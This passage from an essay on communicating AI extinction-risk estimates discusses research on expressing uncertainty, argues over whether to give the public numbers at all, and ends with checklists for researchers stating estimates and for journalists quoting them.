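An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. If that holds for AI, "15%, but I could easily be wrong" may reduce trust more among listeners who already fear AI than among sceptics.

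It isn't clear how far these findings apply to a guess about extinction. The unemployment range ran about 5% either side of the estimate, and the widest range in the follow-up was twice as wide. Doubling the width made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed, but a researcher's range of 5% to 30% is proportionally far wider. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of health advice research, suggests that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. It also describes a Canadian study in which people read about an invented microbe in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions. A researcher who is very unsure of the number might therefore do well to say what people should do about the risk.

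### The case against giving the public any number

Some people who take AI risk seriously think researchers should keep probabilities out of public debate. Most people rarely use explicit probabilities outside weather forecasts and betting, and the idea that AI could kill everyone already sounds strange to them. Combining the two makes both easier to dismiss. Listeners may also treat the number as a fact of nature that nobody can change. On this view, a researcher speaking to the public should say that companies are taking a terrible risk with a technology they can't control, and give percentages only to colleagues who know how to interpret them.

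The events of September give this view some support. Coxon's resignation post gave no probability, yet Axios counted more than 110 million views. Christiano also gave no figure when he warned that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He named an outcome and a condition, which makes clear what has to change. Axios also reported that the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it, but he added his authority and his number at the same time, so nobody can tell which had the effect.

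The objection to reporting a number is strongest when millions of strangers see the number for a few seconds without explanation. It is a weaker argument for using words instead, because listeners interpret the same words as very different probabilities. Journalists will also ask "how likely?", and a researcher who has a number but won't share it will look evasive.

In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser described his list of research reviews as "fairly complete" in the main text and explained in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five that met certain conditions. A researcher could make a similar compromise by giving the public a plain warning and linking to a careful estimate. Few people will follow the link, but those who have to make decisions can use it to find the estimate.

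### Before giving a number

| What to do | Why | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| State the outcome, the end date and the condition in the same sentence as the number | A quotation is then more likely to include them | The sentence is clumsy, and an editor may still cut it |
| Give a best estimate as well as any floor | A floor doesn't tell anyone your actual estimate | Critics can call the estimate too high or too low |
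| Say how far a year's evidence could move it | This separates a first guess from a studied judgment | Some listeners will take the estimate less seriously |
| Say what the estimate relies on, including anything confidential | Others can judge the reasons as well as the number | It takes time, and an employer may object |
| Say whether you have adjusted for colleagues' views | Anyone combining estimates can avoid counting one opinion twice | You may not know how much they have influenced you |
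| Name the scale behind any likelihood term and print its range | 15% is "very unlikely" on one scale and "unlikely" on another | It sounds bureaucratic |
| Below 1%, add odds and a comparison | People have trouble telling tiny percentages apart | The comparison may make the risk seem larger or smaller than you mean |

### Before quoting or using one

Journalists and officials often want to average several estimates. This is reasonable if people answered the same question independently, but public statements about AI risk rarely meet that condition. Suppose one researcher says 50%, assuming that nobody slows AI development, and another says 10%, taking into account everything that might happen. The average, 30%, is not an estimate of either risk.

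Even a proper average can hide a split among experts. If half of them say 1% and half say 39%, the mean is 20%, which none of them believes, so an official should also find out what the two groups disagree about.

| What to ask or do | Why | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "the chance of what, by when, and assuming what?" | The same 10% can describe very different risks | The speaker may not have an answer, which could delay the story |
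| Find the original statement | Retellings change dates and even speakers | It takes time on a deadline |
| Ask what would change the speaker's mind | The answer shows which evidence matters to them | It needs a longer interview |
| Don't turn a floor, a range or a word into a single number | The speaker didn't give one | The headline will be duller |
| Check which systems and years a company's "low risk" covers | It may say nothing about future models | Someone has to read a report of up to 186 pages |
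| Don't average answers to different questions, or answers that people may have copied from each other | The result doesn't describe anyone's view, or counts one view several times | There may be no single figure to report |
| Check whether a policy still makes sense at the lowest and highest credible estimates | If it does, nobody needs to settle the number first | Some policies will fail the test, and someone will then have to judge the probability |
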